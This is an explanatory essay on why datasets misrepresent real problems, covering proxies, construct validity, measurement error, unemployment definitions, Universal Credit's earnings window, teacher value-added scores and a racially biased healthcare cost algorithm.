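# Why datasets may fail to capture the real-world problems they describe

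## What stands between a real problem and the data about it?

A dataset is a collection of records about people, places or events, usually with a row for each case and a column for each attribute. Governments use datasets to count the unemployed, hospitals use them to plan care, and engineers use them to train machine learning models, which are programs that find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. In each case, people rely on records to learn about the world. Their conclusions can be wrong even when every calculation is right, because the records may differ systematically from the facts people take them to describe. Such a difference is a *distortion*. Distortions can arise by accident or because somebody wanted a particular result.

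*Datafication* means turning some part of the world into records that a computer can process. In *Complexity as Design Material*, Windhager, Abdul-Rahman and colleagues (2024) describe it as an active process rather than passive collection, since people decide what to observe, what to digitize and which existing datasets to combine. People can deliberately build a dataset to hide or mislead, they add, but even without bad intentions no dataset offers a "view from nowhere". In machine learning, according to the chapter *Datasets* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, the dataset is also part of how practitioners formulate a problem, and in practice it determines which problem they solve.

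### From the patient to the spreadsheet

A hospital might be able to offer extra care to a few hundred of its chronically ill patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes such programs as providing specially trained nurses and additional primary-care visits to try to prevent serious complications. The hospital's problem is to find the patients this care would help most.

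The staff can't look up which patients should get the extra visits, so they need some idea of what qualifies a patient, and they might settle on "care need". Care need is a *construct*, which is the thing one wants to know about and often can't observe directly. The staff also have to choose what care need means. It could mean how ill a patient is today, how ill the patient will probably be next year, or how much difference the extra visits would make. A patient with an untreatable disease may rank near the top for illness today but near the bottom for how much difference the visits would make.

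The hospital then needs an *operational definition*, the rule for what it will count or measure as care need. The rule "three or more chronic conditions on record in the past twelve months" would include a patient with three mild conditions but exclude one with two severe ones. A *proxy* is a recorded variable that people use in place of the construct; past spending on a patient's care is a common proxy for care need. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a measurement as a measurement of its construct. A rule can be clear and easy to apply but have very little construct validity.

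The people in the records may not match the *target population*, which is all the people, places or events that a conclusion is meant to cover, here perhaps every chronically ill adult in the hospital's district. The hospital has records only of those who came. If those who stay away are sicker, for instance because they cannot take time off work, the result is *selection bias*: error that arises because being recorded is related to the value recorded. Records can also contain people who do not exist. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, drew partly on their own work with data from the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Their list of invalid cases includes "test patients" used to try out new software, "ghost" admissions left over from a faulty move between systems, and admissions that staff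 open for a bed or a piece of equipment so that the laboratory can accept samples from it.

An instrument or a person has to supply every value in the records. Most diagnoses appear as codes from the International Classification of Diseases, a worldwide catalog of conditions. Hospital coders assign them for billing, typically after the patient has gone home. Albu and colleagues point out that a code may stand for a condition the doctors only considered, and that it usually doesn't show when they made the diagnosis.

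Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that compared diagnosis codes with a better source, most often the full medical chart. Sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whose record carries the code for it, ranged from 44.0% to 91.4% across the middle half of the results. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whose record lacks the code, varied much less, from 90.0% to 99.6%. People with a condition are therefore far more likely to be missing the code than people without it are to have the code by mistake, although false codes can still make up a large share of the total when few people have the condition.

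The better source can also be unreliable. Campbell and colleagues saw a high risk of bias in the reference standard of 125 of the 280 studies. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of four Tasmanian emergency departments, reviewers judged 66.8% of the codes accurate, 4.3% incorrect and the rest somewhere in between. The reviewers agreed with one another about accuracy only 69.3% of the time, so the error rate depends partly on who checks the codes.

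Hospital data is then processed in two steps. An engineer copies, links and reformats data from several databases, and a researcher cleans the result. Albu and colleagues found over 40 challenges in these steps. For example, a patient's date of birth may differ between the central system and the emergency department's own software, so a search for emergency patients over 60 gives different lists depending on which date it uses. A search for all patients with catheters can miss those recorded while the system contained a misspelled name for one type of catheter, as well as dialysis patients whose catheters the kidney ward recorded on a special form. The researcher who receives the file can't easily tell that these patients are missing. Cleaning can also introduce errors if the researcher takes a correction that makes sense for one group of patients and applies it to all of them, and Albu and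 colleagues sometimes advise leaving the data alone.

Once the dataset is complete, the analysis can begin. If the hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will get worse, it picks a *label*, the recorded outcome or category that the model learns to predict, such as an emergency admission within a year. The model ranks the patients, and a nurse calls them, starting from the top of the list. By then, many people have made decisions that affect what the list means, and most of them had never heard of the extra-care program.

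### Data as a projection

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call the step from a construct to its proxy a "projection". The geometrical term fits because a projection drops a dimension, and records also drop detail. A ball and a coin held face-on to a lamp both cast a round shadow, so nobody can tell from the shadow alone which object made it. Records have to leave things out, since a record that kept everything about a patient would make the patient no easier to study.

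The process that turns a situation into a record can produce the same record from situations that differ in ways that matter. An empty field under "diabetes" may mean that the patient's test came back negative, that no one tested the patient, or that the coder overlooked the diagnosis.

Totals have the same weakness. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have diabetes, and a code with a sensitivity of 44%, at the low end of the range above. The code identifies 44 of the 100. If it also wrongly marks 56 of the 900 patients without diabetes, which corresponds to a specificity of about 94%, the register shows 100 cases. The total is correct, but 56 of the 100 names are wrong. Flawless coding would produce the same total. The errors may not affect a manager ordering insulin for the district, but they will affect the nurse telephoning the patients on the list.

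So whether a projection has dropped too much depends on the question. More rows of the same kind do not help tell a from b, because the new rows have passed through the same g. A different kind of record, such as the laboratory's own blood sugar results, might help.

### Three spaces and the distance between them

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It examines when a decision procedure treats similar people similarly. Whether two people count as similar depends on which description of them is used, so the paper defines three spaces. Each is a metric space, meaning a set of points with a distance between any two of them.

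- The *construct space* contains people as they really are in the respects that matter for the task. Its distances correctly express how alike two people are for that purpose.
- The *observed space* contains their records. An observation process, g, turns each person p into a record g(p).
- The *decision space* contains the possible outcomes, such as "extra care" and "no extra care".

Friedler and colleagues use the running example of a college that wants to admit students by potential. The college regards grit, or perseverance toward a goal, as part of potential, but it has only a score from a questionnaire that applicants fill in about themselves. In the hospital example, the corresponding spaces contain true care need, the database entries, and the places in the program. An algorithm connects only the second space to the third, but Friedler and colleagues define fairness in terms of the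 first and the third.

To measure how badly an observation process disturbs the picture, they use a quantity called additive distortion. It is narrower than distortion in the general sense, because it concerns only distances between people. Let d(p, q) be the true distance between two people and d′(p, q) the distance between their records. The additive distortion is the smallest number ρ for which

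|d(p, q) − d′(p, q)| ≤ ρ

holds for every pair. Put simply, it is the largest change in distance that recording causes between any two people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have true care needs of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the database records them as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The distance between Ana and Ben grows from 0 to 0.2, the distance between Ben and Carla shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, and the distance between Ana and Carla stays at 0.3. The additive distortion is the largest of these changes, 0.2. If the hospital gives a place to everyone with a recorded need above 0.7, Ana gets one and Ben doesn't, although he needs it just as much.

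Additive distortion measures whether people who are alike still look alike, but not whether their scores are at the right level, or even which end of the scale is which. If the database had shown 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, every score would be too low by 0.2, but the additive distortion would be zero because all the distances are intact. It would also be zero for 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which would make Carla look like the neediest of the three. And because additive distortion is a worst-case figure, a single badly distorted pair among a million patients can determine its value.

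Anyone who uses records as they stand relies on an assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". Formally, it holds that the additive distortion between construct space and observed space is no more than some very small number, such as 0.01. The observed data cannot confirm this, because calculating the distortion requires the true distances, which nobody has. The recorded scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 are equally consistent with an additive distortion of 0, where every score is correct, and with the distortion of 0.2 in the example. Friedler and colleagues conclude that the distances in the construct space are unknowable unless one makes the assumption or learns from another source how the observation process works.

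They also consider a rival assumption, "we're all equal", under which all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. A gap between groups in the records then comes from how the data were recorded. Imagine that patients from one district have an average recorded need of 0.6 and patients from another 0.5. Under the first assumption, the hospital should expect to give more places to the first district, but under the second, it should suspect that its records understate need in the second district. The records are the same in either case, so they cannot show which assumption is right.

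The two assumptions need not be equally good in every case. Taking the record at face value is mostly harmless for a patient's age. It matters much more for something as indirect as care need, and the evidence to justify it has to come from outside the dataset, as when researchers compare codes with charts. Working out how much of a hidden distortion such evidence can recover is a separate and harder problem.

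### Kinds of error, and where they enter

Ben's missing 0.2 could be *random error*, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low and averages out over many measurements. Ben still loses his place, but random error does little harm to an average over thousands of patients. The gap could also be *systematic error*, which does not average out. If the intake form has no box for a common condition, scores will come out too low however many patients fill it in, and a larger dataset will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Or it could be *differential error*, whose size or direction differs between groups, as when scores come out 0.2 too low for patients from Ben's district but not for Ana's neighbors. Differential error ruins comparisons between groups. Friedler and colleagues think that standard techniques can handle plain noise while leaving "what you see is what you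 get" in place, but cannot handle noise that depends on the group.

Measurement errors are only part of what can go wrong between the problem and the decision. Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven somewhat overlapping sources of harm in machine learning, each of which arises at a particular stage between the two.

| Source of harm | Where it enters | How it might look in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
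| Historical bias | The world, before anyone records anything | One district has long had too few clinics, and accurate records carry the shortage forward |
| Representation bias | The people recorded | Pregnant patients are 5% of the sample, so the model has little to learn from |
| Measurement bias | Proxy, instrument or clerk | Doctors underdiagnose a painful condition in women, and the model treats "not diagnosed" as "healthy" |
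| Aggregation bias | Analysis: one model for everybody | A disease progresses differently in men and women, and the model fits neither well |
| Learning bias | Analysis: what the developers optimize | Developers shrink the model to save computing power, and it loses the rare patterns first |
| Evaluation bias | Analysis: the data for testing | The developers test the model on patients unlike those the hospital treats |
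| Deployment bias | Use of the result | Staff use the extra-care score to decide whom to send home early |

Unlike the other biases, historical bias requires no distortion of the data. A model can do harm even when the records it learns from are correct in every detail.

Knowing which link is at fault matters because a fix at one link may do nothing at another. Suresh and Guttag describe two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher finds that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The data included too few women, so the researcher adds records of more women who had heart attacks, which improves the model. In the second, a colleague finds that a model for scoring job applicants rates women too low. Adding more women to the data changes nothing, because the labels are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, and the new records are labeled by the same assessors.

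## What is lost when things are turned into categories and counts?

Applying an operational definition creates facts that did not exist before. For example, whether a person is "unemployed" in the official statistics depends on a rule for who counts, and another rule could classify the same person differently. Even when all the information used to apply the rule is correct, the result can badly misdescribe someone's life.

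### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people on low incomes, and the amount depends on the claimant's monthly earnings. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) draws on a Human Rights Watch report about how the system calculated those earnings. The system added up the wages a claimant received during a rolling one-month window, which began right after they submitted the claim. A claimant with a monthly salary of £1,000 might be paid on March 30 and again on April 29. If both payments fell into one window, the system calculated the monthly wage as £2,000 and based the benefit for May on that figure.

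Both payments were real, and their dates and amounts were right. £2,000 was also the correct total for the money that arrived between the two dates. The error arose when the system treated that total as the person's monthly wage. In Jacobs and Wallach's notation, i is someone's true income and î is the measured figure. A rule that treats the total from one window as someone's income assumes that î = i, meaning there is no measurement error. This assumption is easy to overlook because a wage deposit is a very exact record.

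A higher benefit the next month may not make up for the mistake. If the next wage came on May 30, the window from April 30 to May 29 would contain no wages, and the benefit would go up again. But suppose, to take an invented rule, that a benefit of £900 a month ignores the first £300 of earnings and shrinks by 50p for every pound above that. Someone recorded as earning £1,000 in each of two months gets £550 twice, or £1,100. Someone recorded as earning £2,000 and then nothing gets £50 and then £900, or £950. The second person gets £150 less on the same total wages, because the system has no earnings to ignore in the second month. That person also has to get through a month on £50 of benefit.

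### Six unemployment rates

The official US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), its release for October, people count as unemployed if they had no employment during a particular week, were available for work, and made specific efforts to find a job in the four weeks ending with that week. People who expect to be recalled from a layoff need not have looked. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

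Under these rules, a woman who worked one two-hour shift that week counts as employed, even if she wants a full-time job. A man who wants work but gave up looking two months ago counts as "not in the labor force" rather than unemployed. He is left out of the calculation, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work. In October there were 7.07 million unemployed people in a labor force of 170.68 million, a rate of 4.1%. If half a million of them had stopped looking, the rate would have been 3.9%.

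The Bureau publishes five other measures, some narrower and some broader. The broader ones include people "marginally attached" to the labor force, who want a job, are available, and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. "Discouraged" workers are those among them whose reason for no longer looking is related to the job market, such as believing there are no jobs for them.

| Measure | Who it includes | People in October 2026 (millions) | September rate | October rate |
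|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 3.2 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| U-2 | Unemployed people who lost a job or completed a temporary one | 3.2 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| U-3 (official) | All unemployed people | 7.1 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus discouraged workers | 7.5 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus all other marginally attached people | 8.7 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work but can't get it | 13.5 | 7.6% | 7.9% |

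The broadest rate is about four times the narrowest. In the example above, the half million people who gave up looking would have lowered U-3 but left U-5 and U-6 unchanged. Even U-6 leaves out many people who want a job. In October, about 6.0 million people outside the labor force told the survey that they wanted one, but only 1.6 million of them met the conditions for being marginally attached.

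One measure can also improve while another worsens. Between September and October, the official rate fell by 0.1 percentage points while U-6 rose by 0.3, mainly because 339,000 more people were working part time involuntarily. A single month's change may not last, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in its November release that the number of these part-time workers had then fallen by 384,000, to 4.5 million, and that the official rate was 4.0%.

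The states with the highest unemployment also differ depending on the definition used. FRED Blog's *Geographic differences in unemployment definitions* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares maps of the states under all six measures. Only California, Connecticut, Oregon, Washington and the District of Columbia are in the highest category under both U-1 and U-6. A government that wanted to send money to the places with the worst unemployment would therefore have to choose a definition first.

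Unemployment is unusual in that anyone who dislikes the official definition can look up the others in the same table. *An Exploratory Philosophy of Statistical Data* (2020) gives the intelligence quotient as a case where one definition replaced the others. At the start of the twentieth century, people understood intelligence in many ways. The IQ test defined what counted as intelligence by providing a procedure for assigning it a number, and eventually IQ and intelligence became almost synonymous. According to the paper, figures from different tests are hard to compare, so people who want to use as much data as possible have an incentive to settle on one test, and therefore on one interpretation of intelligence.

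### Nguyen's argument that the loss is built in

In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) argues that losses like these are inherent in large-scale data collection. Institutions collect data so that people who were not there can use them. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter's idea that information is communication between people who don't know one another and so have no personal basis for shared understanding. Before a record can be used elsewhere, anything that makes sense only to those who were present has to be removed.

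Nguyen uses grading as an example. A student's essay gets a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments can take account of what the student was trying to do. A professor can look for originality in one paper and a precise reading of Aristotle in another, or pay special attention to the prose of a student who wants to be a journalist. The comments can also refer to hours of class discussion. Letter grades are easy to average and any university can understand them, whereas a dean or an employer would find much of the feedback hard to follow, and nobody can average a thousand sets of comments.

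The procedure must also give about the same result whoever carries it out. Nguyen calls this property mechanical objectivity and distinguishes it from accuracy. US law sets the standard for drunk driving at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. The real concern is impairment, which begins below that level for some people and above it for others, but any officer with a breathalyzer can apply the rule. Similarly, the right to vote should probably depend on maturity, and some people are good at judging the maturity of those they know well. Their judgment doesn't scale to a whole country, so the law uses the age of 18.

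Before anyone can add records up, someone has to sort them into categories, and the differences within each category disappear. Some databases have a box for free text. The one where Nguyen enters grades lets professors add notes this way, but little of what they write is visible in the totals administrators see.

When officials have to justify decisions with data, they tend to leave out considerations that are hard to count. A city planning a new overpass can easily estimate how much faster people will get to work, but it is much harder to quantify how the overpass will spoil the view or divide a neighborhood. When the US Congress worried about favoritism at the National Endowment for the Arts, it introduced ticket sales as a measure of success that any member of the public could understand. That made favoritism harder to hide, but it also excluded the judgment of people who knew the art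 forms.

Nguyen distinguishes this loss of context from bias that analysts can remove. They can correct for a dataset that contains too many people of one race or income group, but leaving out context is what makes the records usable by strangers. A university could put the comments back, but it couldn't average them. Nguyen once asked a researcher who was building AI to make "good art" how the team had defined the term. The team was using Netflix data on hours of engagement, and the researcher offered to switch to any large dataset with a better definition. Nguyen thinks it very unlikely that one will ever exist, because thousands of people can't record in the same way whether a work moves or teaches someone.

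How much detail a dataset loses depends partly on its audience. Data that forensic doctors collect for other forensic doctors can keep more detail than a ranking meant for the general public, because the doctors share the same training. Some things that are hard to count can also be estimated indirectly. Economists, for instance, estimate the cost of traffic noise by comparing house prices on quiet and noisy streets, so a decision about an overpass can take noise into account. Nguyen shows that any large dataset has to leave something out, but the essay offers telling examples and no systematic evidence of how much the omissions change actual decisions.

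### Forests, acres and falls from haystacks

Such arguments draw on several older books, including James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott, a political scientist, describes how governments made people and land "legible", meaning easy for distant officials to identify and count. They imposed permanent surnames and standard measures, and mapped who owned each plot. Scott's best-known case is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters who cared about revenue described a forest by the timber it would yield, which left out the undergrowth, the game and everything that villagers gathered there. They then replanted forests to suit their tables, in rows of a single species and age, and so removed from the forest itself what the tables had left out. The first generation of trees did well, but the next did much worse, partly because the new forests lacked the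 variety that had kept the soil fertile.

Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) focuses on why officials want numbers. People who distrust an official's judgment may still accept a calculation because it appears impartial. Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Nguyen also draws on the book for an example from Witold Kula's history of land measurement. A "hide" was the amount of land that could support an average family. Assessing one required knowing how fertile the soil was, how many fish were in the river and deer in the woods, and how a drought would affect them. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can work with it, but two forty-acre farms may feed very different numbers of people. Societies tended to change from hides to acres as large central bureaucracies replaced local government.

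In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star ask whose needs a set of categories serves. As Nguyen reports, they looked at the International Classification of Diseases, which had separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in nature it had only "fall from a cliff" and a leftover category that included embankments, haystacks and trees. These categories would help someone studying accidents in nursing homes much more than someone studying accidents on farms. Bowker and Star accept such filtering, since nobody can aggregate data without it, but they worry about what happens when users forget that people designed the categories for a purpose.

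Particular gaps of this kind are often easy to close. The tenth revision of the classification has its own code for falls from trees. The 2020 US census form had separate boxes for Koreans, Chinese and Filipinos and a space for writing in other groups, such as Khmer, and the Census Bureau publishes counts for the separate groups. They are lumped together as "Asian", as Nguyen mentions, only in the summary tables. Still, every finer set of categories leaves something out, so these corrections are compatible with Nguyen's claim that some filtering is unavoidable.

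### Adequate for what?

The main reply to Nguyen is that data is useful only because it leaves things out. *An Exploratory Philosophy of Statistical Data* argues that statistics is only possible between two extremes. If researchers described everyone's mental abilities in such detail that each description fitted only one person, they could conclude only that people differ, which they knew already. If they defined intelligence so broadly that everyone had it to the same degree, they would have no differences to study.

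Discarding context can also protect people. Scott, again following Kula, describes feudal lords who lent grain in small baskets and demanded repayment in larger ones. A standard measure discarded local knowledge, but it also prevented that trick. Similarly, a rule that ignores almost everything about a person leaves whoever applies it little room for prejudice. The voting age is crude, but the alternative is for an official to decide who is mature enough. Registrars in the segregated American South had that kind of discretion over literacy tests, and they used it to keep Black citizens from voting.

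If some loss is both unavoidable and useful, completeness is the wrong standard for judging a dataset. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (2021), the philosophers of science Alisa Bokulich and Wendy Parker propose judging data by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. Sabina Leonelli, also a philosopher of science, goes further and holds that whether something counts as data at all depends on its use as evidence. On such views, it makes little sense to call a dataset good or bad without specifying the purpose.

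Even a person's height can have several correct values, depending on what the measurement is for. Jacobs and Wallach point out that shoes and hair don't normally count toward height but may matter to someone designing a doorway or a vehicle, and that for a wheelchair user, sitting height may be more relevant than standing height. Windhager and colleagues warn that a simplification may also just move the difficulty elsewhere. For example, a standard technique can reduce a dataset with dozens of variables to a flat scatterplot, but then it is hard to say what the two axes mean.

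Whether a dataset is adequate depends on the specific question it is used to answer. The US household survey, for example, can be good enough for measuring the unemployment rate but misleading about the size of the labor force. Some commentators compared the published figures for November 2025 and November 2026 and concluded that the labor force had shrunk by a million. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explained why it probably hadn't. Every January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new estimates of the total population but leaves the earlier months as they were, so a comparison across January mixes real change with a change in the estimates. In an experimental series that adjusts the earlier months too, the labor force grew by 337,000. The unemployment rate is much less affected. If the population estimate is 1% too high, the number of unemployed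 people and the labor force will both be about 1% too high, and dividing one by the other removes the error.

Berger gives another example from the same month, when the median length of unemployment rose to 12.2 weeks, a five-year high. Some people took this as bad news. But almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment had been among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, and with fewer of them in the count, the median rose. It correctly described the people who were still unemployed, but it was a poor guide to whether the job market was getting worse.

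### Where the two sides part

Neither side denies that data omit things, and neither wants to do without data. Leonelli requires data to be portable, and Nguyen's argument also begins with portability. Nguyen calls the demand for public numbers an "incredibly powerful" tool against bias and corruption. He accepts that stories bring in personal bias and that trusting local experts can invite corruption, and he recommends using several methods with different weaknesses.

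To judge whether data are adequate, someone has to be able to say what they are for without looking at what they happen to contain. Nguyen doubts that institutions can keep the purpose separate from the data for long. He cites work by Sina Fazelpour and David Danks on algorithms that predict "student success". Administrators had set the target, and they usually defined success by graduation and dropout rates rather than by mental health or a rich social life. University records are adequate for that purpose, and they look inadequate only to someone who still remembers that success could mean more. Nguyen calls the personal version of this "value capture", as when academics start out wanting to understand something and end up wanting citations.

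A defender of adequacy can answer that this is a mistake about the purpose, not a fault in the standard. Anyone who keeps asking whether engagement hours are adequate for making good art will correctly conclude that they aren't. This defense seems right, but it relies on people sticking to the question, and Nguyen's cases show that institutions sometimes don't. The cases can't establish how often this happens, which is an empirical matter.

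The two views also suggest different responses to a bad measure. Both sides could welcome a rule that counted each wage in the month the person earned it, which would remove the double counting in Universal Credit. For good art, a believer in adequacy would look for better data before giving up on data altogether. Nguyen expects that search to fail and would give more weight to people who know the art form, even though outsiders would then have to trust judgments they cannot easily check.

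## What goes wrong when data measure a stand-in?

Institutions often choose a proxy because they already have it on file, which saves a lot of work. Insurers know what every patient costs, and school districts that want to rate their teachers have every student's test results. But a proxy can mislead when it is also affected by something other than what it is meant to measure, especially when that other factor affects some people more than others.

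### Two assumptions in every measurement

Jacobs and Wallach examine proxies with methods from psychology, education research and political science, fields that have long had to measure constructs, which are things like intelligence or ideology that can't be observed directly. Any such measurement relies on two models. The *measurement model* links the construct to something observable. The *measurement error model* describes how the recorded value of that observable may differ from its true value.

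Height is a simple case because it is observable, which leaves only the error model to worry about. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. Averaging many measurements removes the error only if it is random, and that depends on where the numbers come from. On dating websites, according to a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would therefore make both sexes too tall and exaggerate the difference between them.

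Measuring socioeconomic status, meaning a person's social and economic position relative to others, requires both models. The simplest approach assumes that status equals income and that recorded income equals true income. Recorded income was wrong when the Universal Credit system counted two monthly wages as one month's income. Even when the record is right, status doesn't equal income for an artist who earns little but has a fortune in the bank. Better bookkeeping would fix the Universal Credit problem but wouldn't help with the artist, whose recorded income is already correct.

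### Scoring teachers by their students' tests

Many US school districts rate teachers with *value-added models*, which estimate how much each teacher has contributed to students' academic progress. Jacobs and Wallach look closely at a widely used one, EVAAS, from the software company SAS. Slightly simplified, its measurement model for a student's test score y in a particular subject, grade and year is

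y = μ + Σ wₜτₜ

Here μ is the average score in the state or district, τₜ is the effect of teacher t, and wₜ is the share of the student's instruction that came from that teacher. The sum covers the student's current and earlier teachers. The error model adds a random error that averages zero. Suppose the average is 500, this year's teacher adds 8 points, and last year's teacher, who also taught the student full time, subtracts 3. The expected score is 505. In practice, the software estimates the teachers' effects from many students' scores, and it treats a teacher as average until the data suggest otherwise.

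The model has no term for a private tutor, an illness or a divorce. Because it uses changes in scores, lasting advantages such as well-educated parents matter less than new circumstances that year. These new circumstances mostly cancel out if they affect a few students at random, but if they affect a whole class, they become part of the teacher's estimated effect.

One way to check such scores is *test–retest reliability*, the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so at least one of the scores was probably far off.

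A single case can't show how common such jumps are. If the scores are percentile ranks based on a bell-shaped distribution, and the correlation between one year's scores and the next is 0.5, about one in 570 teachers who score 6 would score 96 or more a year later. With a correlation of 0.3, about one in 100 would. A large city could expect a few such cases at either correlation, so a district that wants to judge its scores needs the correlation for all its teachers.

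The same test would have exposed the fault in Universal Credit, since moving the one-month window by a few days would have changed a claimant's "monthly" income. The test can also raise false alarms when the construct itself changes, such as when adults get shorter with age or a teacher improves.

A measure can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much. Reliability therefore isn't enough to establish construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven aspects.

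| Aspect of validity | Question | Teacher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Good teaching plausibly raises test scores, but a jump from 6 to 96 is not plausible |
| Content | Does the operational definition capture the whole construct and nothing else? | Test scores leave out much of what teachers do, and simply adding up teachers' effects may be too crude |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with other, validated measures of the same construct? | Fifth-grade teacher Sarah Wysocki scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
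| Discriminant | Do the results follow some other construct more closely than they should? | EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor and non-white students |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related things that the model didn't use? | Students of high-scoring teachers should do better later in life |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | Scores that swing widely from year to year would support very few |
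| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Districts have fired teachers over low scores, and teachers have narrowed their lessons to what is on the test |

Content validity is hardest to establish when people disagree about what the construct is. Two parents may both want effective teachers, but one may mean teachers who get children into college, while the other may mean teachers who make children curious. Jacobs and Wallach think a district can measure effectiveness without settling such disputes, but it must say which meaning it has chosen.

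Earlier work describes a dilemma with convergent validity. People distrust a new measure that disagrees with the established one, but if the two agree completely, nobody needs the new one. Districts adopted value-added models partly because they didn't trust principals' reviews, so a defender of the models could say that Wysocki's reviews were wrong, and one teacher's case can't settle whether they were.

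Jacobs and Wallach accept that scores may be lower at poorer schools because better teachers have chosen to work elsewhere, but they think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequality. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives one way to test discriminant validity more formally.

The best evidence for value-added scores concerns their predictive validity. The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) linked the school records of more than a million children to tax data. Students whose teachers had high scores were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. The district wasn't using the scores to evaluate teachers in those years, so teachers had little reason to teach to the test. Value-added scores can therefore be informative about teachers in general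 but still be a poor basis for firing an individual teacher after a bad year. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

One of the best-documented failures of a proxy involves hospitals' extra-care programs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that a large academic hospital used to select patients for such a program. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias in Hospitals* (2019) identifies the seller as Optum. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

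The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program, and it asked the primary care doctors of patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

Outside researchers can usually see only what a commercial algorithm produces. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, knew what it was built to predict, and could find out what later happened to the patients. Their sample covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. All of them had insurance. The researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. In symbols, where R is the score and Y is later health,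 a score is unbiased in this sense if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

which means that at any given score, average health is the same in both groups.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because diagnoses depend on doctors, the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in long-term blood sugar was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

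To see how much this mattered for the program, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital has enrolled patients this way. The simulation never added sicker White patients from below the cutoff, so the 46.5% is better evidence of the size of the gap than of what a fair program would look like.

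### Why a more accurate model would not have helped

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have shown little sign of bias. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Equally sick patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty explains part of the difference, since even insured patients may lack transportation or be unable to leave work. Patients' distrust and doctors' prejudices may also play a part. In a trial they cite, Black patients assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of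 the recommended preventive care.

A little algebra shows why this makes an accurate forecast of cost a biased forecast of need. Suppose a White patient with need N costs f(N), where f rises with need, and a Black patient with the same need costs f(N) − d, where d is some positive amount. A perfect model gives every patient a score equal to their cost. If a White patient with need N₁ and a Black patient with need N₂ have the same score, then

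f(N₂) − d = f(N₁)

so f(N₂) is larger than f(N₁), and the Black patient must be sicker. To put invented numbers on it, let each chronic condition cost $2,000 and let d be $1,800. A White patient with four conditions scores $8,000, while a Black patient needs 4.9 conditions to reach the same score. More data and better software would only bring the model closer to this result.

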